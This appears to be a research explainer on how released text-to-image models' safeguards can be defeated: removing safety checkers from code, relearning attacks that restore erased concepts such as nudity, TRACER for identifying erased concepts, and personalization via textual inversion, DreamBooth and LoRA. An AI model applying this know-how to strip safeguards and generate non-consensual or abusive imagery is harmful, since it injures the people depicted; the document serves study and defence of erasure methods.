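# Relearning and Personalization Attacks on Released Image-Generation Models

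## How image models work and what changes when their weights are public

A text-to-image model is a neural network that produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Some developers run their models only on their own servers, where they can inspect every request. Others publish the model's weights, the numbers the network learned in training, so anyone can download the model, run it on their own computers and change it, outside the developer's control. Black Forest Labs, the company behind the FLUX image models, acknowledges in *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) that if a weakness turns up after release, nobody can withdraw every copy.

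Developers who publish weights therefore have a reason to build protection into the weights themselves. One method is concept erasure, which changes a trained model's weights so that it stops depicting a chosen concept, such as an object, a person, a painter's style or a kind of content. Someone who downloads the model can try to undo the erasure with a relearning attack, which trains the model further until it depicts the concept again. Personalization teaches a model a particular subject or style from a few images, whether or not the developer erased anything. Relearning and personalization both reuse the procedure that originally trained the model.

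### From an image to a latent

Stable Diffusion, the model family that erasure researchers have used most, is a latent diffusion model. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) proposed this design to reduce computation. Earlier diffusion models processed every pixel at every step, even though most of the bits in a digital image record imperceptible detail, and training the strongest of these models could take 150 to 1,000 GPU-days.

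Stable Diffusion uses an autoencoder to compress images. An encoder turns an image $x$ into a much smaller array of numbers $z_0$, called the latent, and a decoder turns a latent back into an image. In the first version of Stable Diffusion, the encoder divides height and width by eight and keeps four numbers at each position, according to the *Stable Diffusion v1-3 Model Card* from CompVis, the research group that published the model. A 512 by 512 colour image holds 786,432 numbers, while its latent holds 16,384, or 48 times fewer. The generating network works entirely on latents, and the decoder runs once, at the end.

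### Learning to predict noise

During training, the software takes the latent of a captioned image and mixes it with random noise:

$$z_t = \sqrt{a_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-a_t}\; e$$

Here $e$ is an array with the same shape as the latent, filled with random numbers from a standard normal distribution. The number $a_t$ follows a fixed schedule, going from close to 1 at small $t$, when the latent is almost clean, to close to 0 at the last step, when it is almost all noise.

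The network, written $\epsilon_\theta$ where $\theta$ stands for all its weights, receives the noisy latent, the step $t$ and the prompt $c$, and outputs a guess at the noise. The training loss is the squared error of that guess, averaged over images, steps and draws of noise:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert e - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

Training computes how a small change in each weight would alter this loss and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. The model learns concepts such as bicycles and Van Gogh because captions improve its guesses, even though the loss formula contains no specific concepts. When noise hides most of a picture, the caption "a bicycle against a wall" helps the network distinguish the picture from the noise.

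Rearranging the first formula turns the predicted noise into an estimate of the clean latent, $\hat z_0 = (z_t - \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\epsilon_\theta)/\sqrt{a_t}$. As Ho and Salimans (2022) explain in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, the predicted noise also estimates the gradient of the log-probability of the noisy data, up to a negative scale factor. Subtracting some of the predicted noise therefore moves the latent towards images that are more probable under the prompt.

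To generate a picture, the software starts from pure noise and works backwards through the steps. In the standard update, which Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models*, give in a slightly different notation,

$$z_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{r_t}}\left(z_t - \frac{1-r_t}{\sqrt{1-a_t}}\;\hat e\right) + \sigma_t n, \qquad r_t = \frac{a_t}{a_{t-1}}$$

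Here $\hat e$ is the predicted noise, $n$ is fresh noise, and $\sigma_t$ sets how much fresh noise to add. Each pass removes some of the noise, and the next pass makes a new prediction from what is left.

### Where the prompt enters

A separate text encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns them into a sequence of vectors, which the denoising network receives instead of words. The first version of Stable Diffusion uses an existing encoder, CLIP, which stays fixed throughout training, whereas Rombach and colleagues had trained the text encoder and the denoiser together.

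These vectors reach the denoiser, a convolutional network of a type called a U-Net, through its cross-attention layers. Each layer computes

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

with $Q = W_Q\,\varphi(z_t)$, $K = W_K\,\tau(c)$ and $V = W_V\,\tau(c)$. In these expressions $\varphi(z_t)$ is the network's current representation of the image, $\tau(c)$ is the encoded prompt, $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and the three $W$ matrices are learned weights. Every position in the image yields a query, and every token yields a key and a value. The softmax converts the match between a query and all the keys into shares that add up to one, and the position then receives the values mixed in those shares. So a region where a bicycle is forming can draw mainly on the token "bicycle", while the region behind it draws on "wall".

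The prompt affects Stable Diffusion's U-Net only through $W_K$ and $W_V$. These matrices are a small part of the network, so they are a natural target for breaking the link between a word and a picture, and some erasure methods edit them directly.

A network trained this way often follows its prompt only loosely. Classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans introduced, strengthens the effect. In training, the software now and then replaces the caption with an empty one, written $\varnothing$, so that a single network learns to predict noise both with and without a prompt. (CompVis dropped 10% of the captions for its later version 1 checkpoints.) At generation time the network makes both predictions and the software combines them:

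$$\hat e = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)$$

Many papers write the same formula as $\epsilon_\theta(\varnothing) + \beta\,[\epsilon_\theta(c) - \epsilon_\theta(\varnothing)]$, with $\beta = 1+w$. At $\beta = 0$ the prompt has no effect, and at $\beta = 1$ the formula returns the ordinary prediction for the prompt. Above 1, it goes past that prediction, further from what the model would predict without a prompt. Stronger guidance produces better-looking but less varied images. OpenAI's DALL-E 2, Google's Imagen and Stable Diffusion all adopted the method, according to the survey *Generative Models* (2026).

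The bracketed difference isolates what a prompt contributes to the prediction. If someone alters the weights so that the prediction for "Van Gogh" equals the prediction for an empty prompt, the difference is zero and no setting of $\beta$ brings the style back. An attacker can learn what to restore by computing the same difference from a model that has not had the concept erased.

Newer models such as FLUX use flow matching, which keeps the overall scheme but changes what the network predicts. The noisy latent lies on a straight line between image and noise, $z_s = (1-s)z_0 + s\,e$, with $s$ running from 0 to 1. Differentiating with respect to $s$ gives the velocity along that line, $e - z_0$, and the network $v_\theta$ learns to predict it by minimising $\lVert (e - z_0) - v_\theta(z_s,s,c)\rVert^2$. Generation starts at $s=1$ and follows the predicted velocity backwards to $s=0$. Predicting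 velocity carries the same information as predicting noise, since $z_s + (1-s)v$ recovers the noise and $z_s - s\,v$ recovers the clean latent. FLUX also uses a transformer, the architecture of large language models, instead of a U-Net. Tae, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Concept Score Relearning* that most attacks on weights are fitted so closely to one of these architectures that they do not carry over easily to the other, so results on Stable Diffusion may not hold for FLUX.

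### Checkpoints and fine-tuning

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at some point in training. It is common to continue training from an existing checkpoint. For example, CompVis lists four checkpoints for the first version of Stable Diffusion, and two of them, v1-3 and v1-4, continue from v1-2 on different selections of images.

Fine-tuning means continuing to train an already trained model, usually on a small dataset. In its plain form, it uses the loss given above and adds only new images and captions. It needs far less data and computing than training from scratch because the model has already learned to generate images. The user can save the result as a complete new checkpoint or as a LoRA adapter, a small file of low-rank weight changes that software loads on top of the original model.

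Fine-tuning a model to suppress a concept is the same kind of operation as fine-tuning it to bring the concept back, but with a different target. The developer who suppresses the concept has more resources, but a stranger who restores it fine-tunes the model last.

### Which safeguards survive release

A downloader's options for getting around a safeguard depend on where it sits in the system. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has the weakest arrangement. In its public repository, CompVis' *stable-diffusion-v1-4*, the safety checker has its own folder, separate from those for the text encoder, the U-Net and the autoencoder. According to a copy of the model's card on a hosting service, DeepInfra's *Stable Diffusion v1-4*, the checker compares each image, after it is generated, with a built-in list of sexual concepts, which the developers hid to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer. Hiding the list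 does little for a released model, because a user who deletes the call to the checker still receives the image. Yuan and colleagues argue more generally that filters are ineffective in open-source models because users can easily remove them from the code.

The same goes for a filter that screens prompts, and for a watermark if the software adds it after generating the image. These measures can be strong on a developer's own server, where the user has no access to the code. A licence that requires people to keep the filters on still applies after the download, and it may matter a good deal to a business with something to lose, but it can't technically prevent anyone from running the model without them.

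If a model saw few or no images of a concept in training, its weights hold little about it, so filtering the training data leaves no safeguard for a user to switch off. But filtering has drawbacks, as Stability AI found when it removed adult content from the data for Stable Diffusion 2.0. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), the filter also dramatically cut the number of people in the dataset, and users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. The company loosened the filter, while still aiming to exclude adult content, and fine-tuned version 2.0 on the new selection to make version 2.1, which rendered people and anatomy better. This repair was harmless, but it shows that further training can fill a gap left by filtering, and anyone with the weights and suitable images can do further training.

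Concept erasure and other safety fine-tuning change the model's weights, so they are also included when someone downloads the model, and the user cannot remove them by deleting a folder. It is harder to tell whether the altered model has lost the concept or only stopped producing it on request. The obvious way to find out is to fine-tune the model further, which can also make the safeguard fail.

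### The models in the tests, and what their developers say

Most published experiments on erasure and relearning use Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2.1 or FLUX.1 [dev], which are quite different starting points. CompVis warns that version 1's training data came from a collection containing adult material and that the model is not fit for products without additional safety mechanisms. Version 2.1 was trained on the filtered data just described. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 [dev]*, the card for a flow-matching model with 12 billion parameters (individual weights), lists forbidden uses, including non-consensual nudity and the exploitation of minors, but doesn't mention data filtering or suppression in the weights. The company's later *Training Data Disclosure* (2026) says the company takes steps to filter harmful and illegal content from training data for the FLUX family as a whole.

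Researchers typically apply an erasure method themselves and then attack it. This tests published methods under known conditions, but it provides less evidence about whatever a company did privately to a newer model.

Many newer models are now available. Black Forest Labs (2025) launched FLUX.2 in November 2025, and HiDream (2026) released the weights of the 8-billion-parameter HiDream-O1-Image in May 2026. Noqta's *Krea AI Open-Sources Krea 2* (2026) reports that Krea followed in June with the 12-billion-parameter Krea 2, which has two checkpoints, one meant specifically for fine-tuning. The Decoder's *Ideogram 4.0 drops as an open-weight model with native 2K resolution* reports that users can also fine-tune Ideogram 4.0's weights on their own data. Z.ai's GLM-Image, the subject of *Refining Words in Pictures*, plans the layout in one stage and fills in detail in another. Several of these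 developers promote their models as easy to train further.

Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2-dev*, the model card for the 32-billion-parameter version of FLUX.2, reports that the company filtered sexual content and known child sexual abuse material out of the training data, then ran several rounds of fine-tuning to suppress certain concepts. Both measures shaped the weights. The card also describes input and output filters, which are separate code. The licence requires users to run these filters or review images by hand, and the company may contact known deployers at random to check that they do. The company released the smallest FLUX.2 models under Apache 2.0, a general software licence that has no such requirement.

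Before releasing its FLUX.2 models, Black Forest Labs hired an outside firm, Cinder, to test them with nearly 4,000 prompts aimed at non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. The company reports over ten times fewer vulnerabilities than in other popular released models, and 77 to 98% fewer than in its own earlier checkpoints. Human labellers judged the outputs, which strengthens the test. But the company commissioned the work and published the comparison as rates relative to the worst model tested, so readers cannot tell how often FLUX.2 failed. The company also found that ordinary moderation removes nearly all the remaining failures, but this holds only where someone keeps the moderation on.

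None of these tests changed the model's weights. Black Forest Labs acknowledges that the evaluation "could not directly measure robustness to adversarial modification", and names fine-tuning and LoRA adapters as examples. It expects its safeguards to increase the skill, data and computing power an attacker needs. This is plausible, but the company reports no measurement of the increase.

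## What the attacker has, knows and wants

Whether a safeguard makes an attack harder depends on who is attacking. Researchers describe the attacker in a threat model, a list of assumptions about what the attacker can do and wants to achieve. For released image models, the most important assumptions are about the attacker's access, knowledge, data, budget and aim. Published attacks differ on all five, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing these assumptions.

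### The five assumptions

Everyone who attacks a released model has the erased model's weights. Some attackers also have the original model and can use it to compute what to restore. Concept Score Relearning, for example, is a relearning attack that trains the erased model towards targets computed from the original. Tae and colleagues, who developed it, state that it is "not an erased-model-only attack".

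An attacker may know the name of the erased concept, the erasure method and the weights it changed. Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, assumed that the attacker knows the method, and they tailored an attack to each of the seven methods they studied. Tae and colleagues' attacker needs to know only the concept. Yuan and colleagues assumed even less knowledge. Their attacker knows what kind of prompts the model accepts, but not what the developer erased. Such an attacker would have to guess which prompts would show whether the erased concept had returned. The experiment doesn't show this difficulty, because Yuan and colleagues knew that they had erased Van Gogh's style.

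The attacker may have images of the target, unrelated images, or no images. Pham and colleagues' attacker finds a few examples of the target with an image search. Tae and colleagues' attacker generates images with the original model and needs no outside ones. Yuan and colleagues tried two kinds of unrelated images: the developer's training images that don't show the erased concept, as if they had leaked, and new images resembling them. In one test on a small model from which the class "automobile" had been erased, a classifier recognised cars in up to 75% of the outputs after fine-tuning on the leaked images, and in up to 45% after fine-tuning on the similar ones. For their larger Van Gogh test, Yuan and colleagues generated the unrelated images with the original model, assuming that the erased model could have made equally good ones.

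The attacker's budget includes computing time and skill. Tae and colleagues' attack took about 2.4 minutes on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 5 minutes on FLUX.1 [dev] with one data-centre GPU, and the attacker needs to run it only once per concept. The prompt attacks they ran for comparison took up to 52 minutes for each prompt. A developer who claims that a model resists relearning therefore needs to say how much computing by the attacker the claim covers.

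Some attackers may need only one recognisable picture of the erased concept. Others want a model that depicts the concept reliably and still draws everything else well, which is harder because careless fine-tuning can make the model worse at drawing other things. An attacker may also just want to learn which concepts the developer erased.

### Four cases

These assumptions combine in many ways, but four cases cover most of the research on changing a released model's weights.

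| Case | What the person has | Safeguard under test | What failure means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring a concept the model once knew | The erased weights, the concept's name, and images of it or the original model | Concept erasure | The model depicts the concept again after modest further training |
| Teaching a concept the model never knew, such as a private person | Any released weights and a few images of the subject | Immunization, or protective changes to the photographs | The model depicts that particular subject recognisably |
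| Restoring a concept without knowing which one the developer erased | The erased weights and unrelated images | Erasure, without help from secrecy about its target | The concept returns although the attacker never supplied it |
| Restoring a concept by accident | The erased weights and ordinary images for some other purpose | The durability of erasure in normal use | The user passes on a model that has lost its safeguard, perhaps without noticing |

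Erasure cannot protect a private person whom the model never learned to depict, because the weights contain no likeness to remove. A developer could erase every celebrity the model can depict and leave that person just as exposed. If someone then teaches the model that person's face, either immunization or the protection on the photographs has failed, and the result is not evidence about how well erasure works.

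It is not always clear whether a model had learned a concept before an attack. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023) point out in *To Generate or Not?* that Stable Diffusion 2.0 can still produce harmful content, even though its developer filtered the training data. Outsiders can seldom inspect that data, so they may not know whether an attack revived a concept or taught it for the first time.

An erased concept can also return by accident, without an attacker. *Unstable Unlearning* (2024) reports that fine-tuning on seemingly unrelated concepts can bring an erased one back, and that it can appear even when the user asks for something else. Such a user has no reason to test for the erased concept. A threat model that assumes an intelligent adversary leaves out these users, who may be far more common than attackers.

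### Prompt attacks leave the weights alone

A prompt attack searches for inputs that make the erased model depict the concept, without changing any weights. Many papers on erasure test only this kind of attack. One early erasure method was presented as difficult to circumvent because it modifies the weights. Pham and colleagues circumvented erasure without changing the weights back, by learning new word vectors that no dictionary word produces and feeding them to the erased models. For one method that edits the cross-attention matrices, erasure had reduced a classifier's average accuracy on ten kinds of object from 77.9% to 2.9%. The learned vectors raised it to 59.4%, recovering about three quarters of the loss.

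Pham and colleagues ruled out changes to the weights because they considered fine-tuning on enough example images a "trivial approach" to undoing erasure. This restriction made their result more surprising, and later work has kept it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes adversarial attacks as manipulating prompts or text embeddings. In *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026) define an "adaptive" adversary who has the full weights but does not change them. Their method reduces the attack success rate, the share of test prompts that produce images in which a detector finds the concept, by a factor of up to 14. This result is useful for understanding attacks through inputs, but it does not show what happens when someone trains the model further.

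The two kinds of attack are close relatives mathematically. Zhang and colleagues add three to five tokens in front of a prompt and choose them to solve

$$\min_{c'}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert e - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,c')\rVert^2\right]$$

where $\theta^*$ are the erased model's weights, $z_t$ is a noisy version of a picture that shows the erased concept, and $c'$ is the altered prompt. Relearning by ordinary fine-tuning starts from the same weights and minimises the same error, but it keeps the prompt fixed and adjusts the weights. A prompt attacker can change only a handful of tokens to lower it, while a relearning attacker can change any weight in the network. Access to the original model can help with either. An earlier prompt attack, P4D, replaces the true noise $e$ with the original model's prediction, much as Tae and colleagues do when they adjust weights.

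A model can pass a prompt test and fail a relearning test because an attacker who controls only the prompt can get only what the network already produces for some input. If erasure has changed the network's response to every wording near the concept, a prompt search finds nothing, but a small change to the weights may still reverse the edit. *ReLAPSe* (2026) argues that most safety methods change what a model outputs without explicitly removing its ability to depict the content.

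The model takes starting noise as input as well as text. *TINA* (2026) leaves the prompt empty and searches for a starting noise from which the erased model regenerates the concept. It targets defences that developers have hardened only against hostile wording. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) looks at ordinary random noise, without a search. With such noise, standard erasure suppresses the strongest responses to the concept but leaves weaker ones. Like prompt attacks, both attacks leave the model's weights unchanged, but a defence against one may not stop the other.

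A relearning attack can also fail to recover a concept that a clever prompt still reaches, since the result depends on the attack's target, budget and choice of weights. Tae and colleagues tested relearning and prompt attacks on a copy of FLUX.1 [dev] from which they had erased Picasso's style. A classifier placed Picasso among its top three guesses for 10% of the erased model's pictures. After an existing relearning attack the figure was 6%, while a prompt attack reached 70%. Their own relearning attack then reached 86%, so the 6% was due more to the weakness of the earlier relearning attack than to the model's resistance.

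One of their tests, on nudity with Stable Diffusion 1.4, shows the opposite pattern. The erased model scored 10.5% with the plain prompt, three prompt attacks scored 0%, 0% and 9.5%, and relearning scored 38.3%. I would not read much into the zeros, because an attacker who gets worse results than with the plain prompt can go back to it. Scores this low partly reflect poor searches, and a more careful prompt attacker might have done better.

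### When the original model is still public

Most relearning experiments start from public models, so an obvious objection is that an attacker who wanted pictures in Van Gogh's style would download the original, which already makes them. The objection is especially clear for Tae and colleagues' threat model. Their attacker must have the original before starting and uses it to generate pictures of the concept that the attack restores, and so gains little by repairing the erased copy.

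On this view, relearning is a diagnostic that can help a researcher judge whether erasure removed a concept or left it easy to recover. This is worth knowing before a developer relies on the same method for a new model. But a high success rate on Stable Diffusion 1.4 does not mean that publishing the attack let people who wanted the content do anything they couldn't do before.

The objection fails if the developer never released the original. As long as Black Forest Labs keeps the FLUX.2 checkpoints from before its safety fine-tuning private, an attacker has only the suppressed version, and relearning may be the way to get the missing capability. Relearning may also be worthwhile when a public original exists but is much weaker than the new model. Someone can already make poor images with an old model, so the added danger is that a restored new model would make better ones, or make them more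 easily. The difference could be small or very large, depending on the concept and on which other models people can download.

The availability of an original also makes no difference to the accidental user. A business that picks an erased model for its safeguard still needs that safeguard to last, even if an unsafe version was always available. I therefore think durable erasure matters even for old public models, though less as a defence against determined attackers.

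Relearning is a real threat when the original, unsuppressed model is private, but the attacker then cannot use that model as the strongest experiments do. Tae and colleagues' success rates therefore do not carry over directly to a model like FLUX.2. The attacker would have to fine-tune on images from elsewhere, or on unrelated images as Yuan and colleagues did. Images of a common object or by a famous painter are easy to collect, so lacking the original probably makes the attack less efficient without preventing it. Outside researchers will find this hard to measure because they have no unsuppressed version for comparison either.

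### Identifying what a developer erased

Not knowing which concepts were erased could hinder an attacker, so a developer might keep the list secret, for example if it includes people who asked for protection. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an attacker can recover the list from the weights.

In this setting, a publisher takes a public model, erases an unknown number of concepts and releases the result. The attacker has the weights of both models and a vocabulary that contains the erased concepts among many other words. The attacker does not know which erasure method the publisher used and does not generate any images.

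Their method, TRACER, begins by subtracting the original weights $W$ from the erased weights $W'$ in each matrix, giving $\Delta W = W' - W$. If a layer receives a vector $x$ that represents a word, the edit changes the layer's response by $\Delta W x$. The squared size of that change is

$$\lVert \Delta W x\rVert^2 = x^{\top}\left(\Delta W^{\top}\Delta W\right)x$$

The matrix in brackets records which input directions the edit affects most. If the publisher erased "church", the vector for "church" should lie close to one of these directions. TRACER rescales the matrices so that a few heavily edited layers do not dominate the sum, then adds together the matrices from layers that receive the same kind of input. The sum, $G$, records which input directions the erasure affects most across those layers. TRACER also encodes every word in the vocabulary and reduces the components that most words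 share, which would otherwise give many unrelated words a high score.

It then looks for a set of words $S$ that accounts for as much of the footprint as possible:

$$\phi(S) = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(P_S\,G\,P_S)}{\operatorname{tr}(G)}$$

Here $P_S$ projects onto the space spanned by the vectors for the words in $S$, and $\operatorname{tr}$ adds up a matrix's diagonal entries. A value of 1 means that the chosen words explain the whole footprint. TRACER picks words one at a time, taking the one that explains the most of what is left. While erased concepts remain, the best candidate usually explains much more than the others. This gap shrinks sharply once TRACER has found them all, so the point where it shrinks gives an estimate of how many concepts the publisher erased.

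Deng and colleagues counted a result as correct only if it named every erased concept and nothing else. Searching a vocabulary of 1,000 object names, TRACER averaged at least 98% accuracy on each of twelve erasure methods for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and made no errors on the two methods they tried on FLUX.1. Its lowest score for painters' styles in any setting was 92%. The obvious alternative is to generate pictures of every candidate with both models and see which ones differ. When the publisher had erased five objects with a common fine-tuning method, this approach found only 16% of them, even when given the correct number, while TRACER found them all and needed only seconds.

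Three of the twelve methods were designed to withstand later attacks, and TRACER identified their targets every time, so making a concept hard to restore evidently does not hide which concept was removed.

The numbers are impressive, but the test was rather favourable to TRACER. The erased concepts were familiar objects and artists, the vocabulary always contained them, and the two models differed only because of the erasure. A developer who combines erasure with other fine-tuning would leave a messier difference between the weights, and TRACER might do worse. Deng and colleagues also left out faces, because the erasure methods they checked damaged other content along with the target identities. Their motivating example, a secret list of protected people, is therefore untested.

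Even so, when both the original and the modified model are public, it is no longer safe to assume that an attacker doesn't know what was erased. An attacker can identify the erased concept first and then aim a relearning attack at it. This attacker could also depict the concept with the original model, but Deng and colleagues answer that the original can depict a great many people without indicating which of them the publisher chose to protect. They are concerned about disclosure of the list of protected people, which could direct unwanted attention to those on it.

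TRACER cannot run in this form if the developer keeps the original model private, which is also when relearning poses the greater threat. In that case, keeping the suppressed concepts secret may still slow an attacker, but only for specific targets such as individual people or artists. Developers often use the model card to announce the broad categories they suppress, and an attacker who wants sexual content doesn't need TRACER to know what to look for.

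## How a model is taught a particular person or style

A relearning attack restores something the model could once generate. But a model may never have learned what a family's dog looks like or how a little-known illustrator draws, and a prompt that produces either can be hard to find. In *An Image is Worth One Word*, Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022) tested how well written descriptions work for this. They showed people four pictures of an object, such as a patterned teapot, and asked them to describe it well enough for an artist to recreate it, in at most 12 or at most 30 words. Images generated from these descriptions had the object's main features but often missed finer ones, such as colour patterns. The descriptions also made the model worse at following the rest of the prompt.

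Personalization teaches a model a particular person or style from pictures instead of a description. Most methods train with the usual noise-prediction loss. Only the images and the trainable parameters differ from ordinary training (Styborski, Lyu and colleagues, 2025, *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?*). Those parameters can be a single word vector, the whole network, or a few thin matrices added to it.

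### Textual inversion learns one word

The text encoder starts by looking up each token of a prompt in a table of vectors. Textual inversion, the method that Gal and colleagues introduced, adds a vector $v$ to this table for an invented word, written $S_*$, and freezes everything else. Training looks for the vector that best explains three to five pictures of the subject:

$$v_* = \arg\min_{v}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert e - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c_v)\rVert^2\right]$$

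Here $z_t$ is a noisy latent of one of the pictures, and $c_v$ is a neutral prompt such as "a photo of $S_*$", where $v$ is the vector for the invented word $S_*$. Training adjusts only $v$. Afterwards $S_*$ works like any other word, so the user can ask for "an oil painting of $S_*$". If the pictures share a style instead of an object, and the training prompts are "a painting in the style of $S_*$", the word represents that style.

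The learned word vector has 768 entries in the first version of Stable Diffusion and takes up only about 3 kilobytes. Learning a concept was slow, however, and took Gal and colleagues roughly two hours on two data-centre GPUs. They also found that the method tends to capture the gist of an object but miss its exact shape.

When Gal and colleagues used two or three invented words for a subject instead of one, the likeness stayed about the same, but the images followed prompts considerably less well. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Guidance*, offer an explanation based on cross-attention, the mechanism through which the words of the prompt influence each part of an image. With an ordinary word such as "dog", Stable Diffusion 2.1 spread its attention fairly evenly over the prompt. When they replaced that word with a learned one, the learned word received a median of 86% of the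 attention, and words such as "purple", "rug" and "forest" received almost none. Going from one learned word to five improved the likeness but left even less attention for the rest of the prompt.

These percentages are a rough guide to a word's influence. Styborski and colleagues note that the text encoder mixes information between words before cross-attention, so one word's share can include the effects of others. But Kim and colleagues also found that the model followed prompts less closely as the learned word's share rose, which supports their account.

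Their remedy is to separate the subject from the scene. They train the invented word on its own, with no surrounding text, and then use two guidance terms when generating:

$$\hat e = \epsilon_\theta(\varnothing) + \gamma_1\left[\epsilon_\theta(c_{\text{scene}}) - \epsilon_\theta(\varnothing)\right] + \gamma_2\left[\epsilon_\theta(S_*) - \epsilon_\theta(\varnothing)\right]$$

Each bracket is the difference that classifier-free guidance uses to isolate a prompt's contribution. The two words or phrases no longer compete for attention, and the user can separately strengthen the likeness with $\gamma_2$ or the scene with $\gamma_1$. Kim and colleagues report that this also improves methods that fine-tune the network or use a reference photograph.

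Textual inversion changes no weights, so using it on an erased model, as Pham and colleagues did, counts as a prompt attack.

### DreamBooth retrains the network

In the same month, Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022), in *DreamBooth*, instead let all the weights change. Gal and colleagues had avoided this because fine-tuning on a few examples typically makes a network forget other things. But Ruiz and colleagues found that large text-to-image models learned a new subject surprisingly well if the training was set up carefully.

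DreamBooth also uses three to five pictures. It gives them all the same caption, which combines a rare word with the subject's class, as in "a [V] dog". The rare word should mean as little as possible to the model beforehand. An English word such as "special" works less well because the model first has to separate it from its usual meaning.

The class name lets the model use what it learned about dogs in earlier training, so it can draw this dog from behind even if every photograph shows it from the front. To test how much the class name matters, Ruiz and colleagues trained on five subjects with the right class name, a wrong one or none. They measured likeness as the average similarity between generated and real pictures as represented by DINO, an image network. DINO learned without labels, so it was not trained to treat two different dogs as the same thing. The average similarity was 0.744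 with the right class name, 0.454 with a wrong one and 0.303 with none. When they called a backpack a "can", some of the generated backpacks were cylindrical.

The loss has two terms. Written for noise prediction, as Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, give it, it is

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert e - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c_V)\rVert^2\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert e' - \epsilon_\theta(z'_{t'}, t', c_{\text{class}})\rVert^2\right]$$

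The first term is the instance loss. Its latents $z_t$ come from the photographs of the subject, and $c_V$ is the caption with the rare word. The second term is the prior-preservation loss. Its caption $c_{\text{class}}$ is "a dog", and its latents $z'$ come from pictures that the model generated for that caption before fine-tuning. The first term teaches the model one particular dog, and the second trains it to keep generating dogs in general. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

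Training without the second term causes language drift. The caption contains "dog" as well as the rare word, so "dog" comes to mean this particular dog, and the model gradually forgets how to draw others. Leaving it out also makes images of the subject less varied, and they tend to repeat the poses and backgrounds of the few photographs.

Ruiz and colleagues measured both effects on 15 subjects with Google's Imagen. To measure drift, they had the model generate random members of the class and compared them with the real subject. A high similarity meant that the class was collapsing into one individual. The similarity was 0.664 without the second term and 0.493 with it. Adding the term raised diversity only slightly, from 0.371 to 0.391, and slightly reduced likeness to the subject, from 0.712 to 0.684. The term mainly helps by keeping the rest of the model usable, which matters less to someone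 who only wants pictures of the one subject.

DreamBooth took about five minutes on one data-centre GPU. Most of its failures involved placing the subject in new settings. A backpack could change colour with its surroundings, for example, and an unusual setting might not appear at all. The resulting model file is also large. *IP-Adapter* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists 860 million trainable weights for a full fine-tune of Stable Diffusion, which take up about 1.7 gigabytes at two bytes each. A user would have a separate file of this size for each subject.

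### LoRA stores the change as two thin matrices

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, shrinks the file. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, developed it for language models, on the hypothesis that adapting a model to a new task needs only a simple change to each weight matrix. They keep the original matrix $W_0$ fixed and write the change as a product:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The small number $r$ is the rank. Training adjusts $A$ and $B$ and keeps $W_0$ fixed.

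A 768 by 768 matrix has $768 \times 768 = 589{,}824$ entries. A rank-4 change to it needs $768 \times 4 = 3{,}072$ entries for $B$ and the same number for $A$, or 6,144 in total, which is about 1% of the full matrix. $A$ reduces an input vector $x$ to four numbers, and $B$ turns those numbers into an adjustment to the layer's output. The adapter needs fewer entries because it responds to only four directions in the input, whereas full fine-tuning could respond to all 768. It can still learn a subject because many layers can each make a small adjustment.

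Training an adapter takes fewer resources than training the full model, mainly because it uses less memory. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) explains that a common training algorithm stores two running averages for every weight it adjusts. For the matrix above, an adapter requires 12,288 stored numbers instead of about 1.2 million. When Hu and colleagues adapted the language model GPT-3, memory use fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. Training time fell by only about a quarter, because every training step still has to run the whole network.

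The same arithmetic keeps adapter files small, which makes them easy to share. Hu and colleagues' GPT-3 adapter took up 35 megabytes, against 350 gigabytes for a full copy of the model, although the user still needs the model as well. Image models are much smaller than GPT-3, but their adapters are small for the same reason. *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) reports that a growing number of high-quality adapters were publicly available by 2025. Someone who downloads an adapter that another person trained needs no photographs of the subject and doesn't have to train anything.

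Adapters are easy to combine because they are additions. Software can compute $W_0 + BA$ once and run the model at its usual speed, then subtract $BA$ to get the original back or add a different adapter. It can also load two at once, one for a dog and one for a watercolour style:

$$W = W_0 + B_1A_1 + B_2A_2$$

The sum may not work well, because each adapter learned its change without the other. *CopyCat* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists several methods for combining separately learned subjects, which suggests that simple addition often isn't enough.

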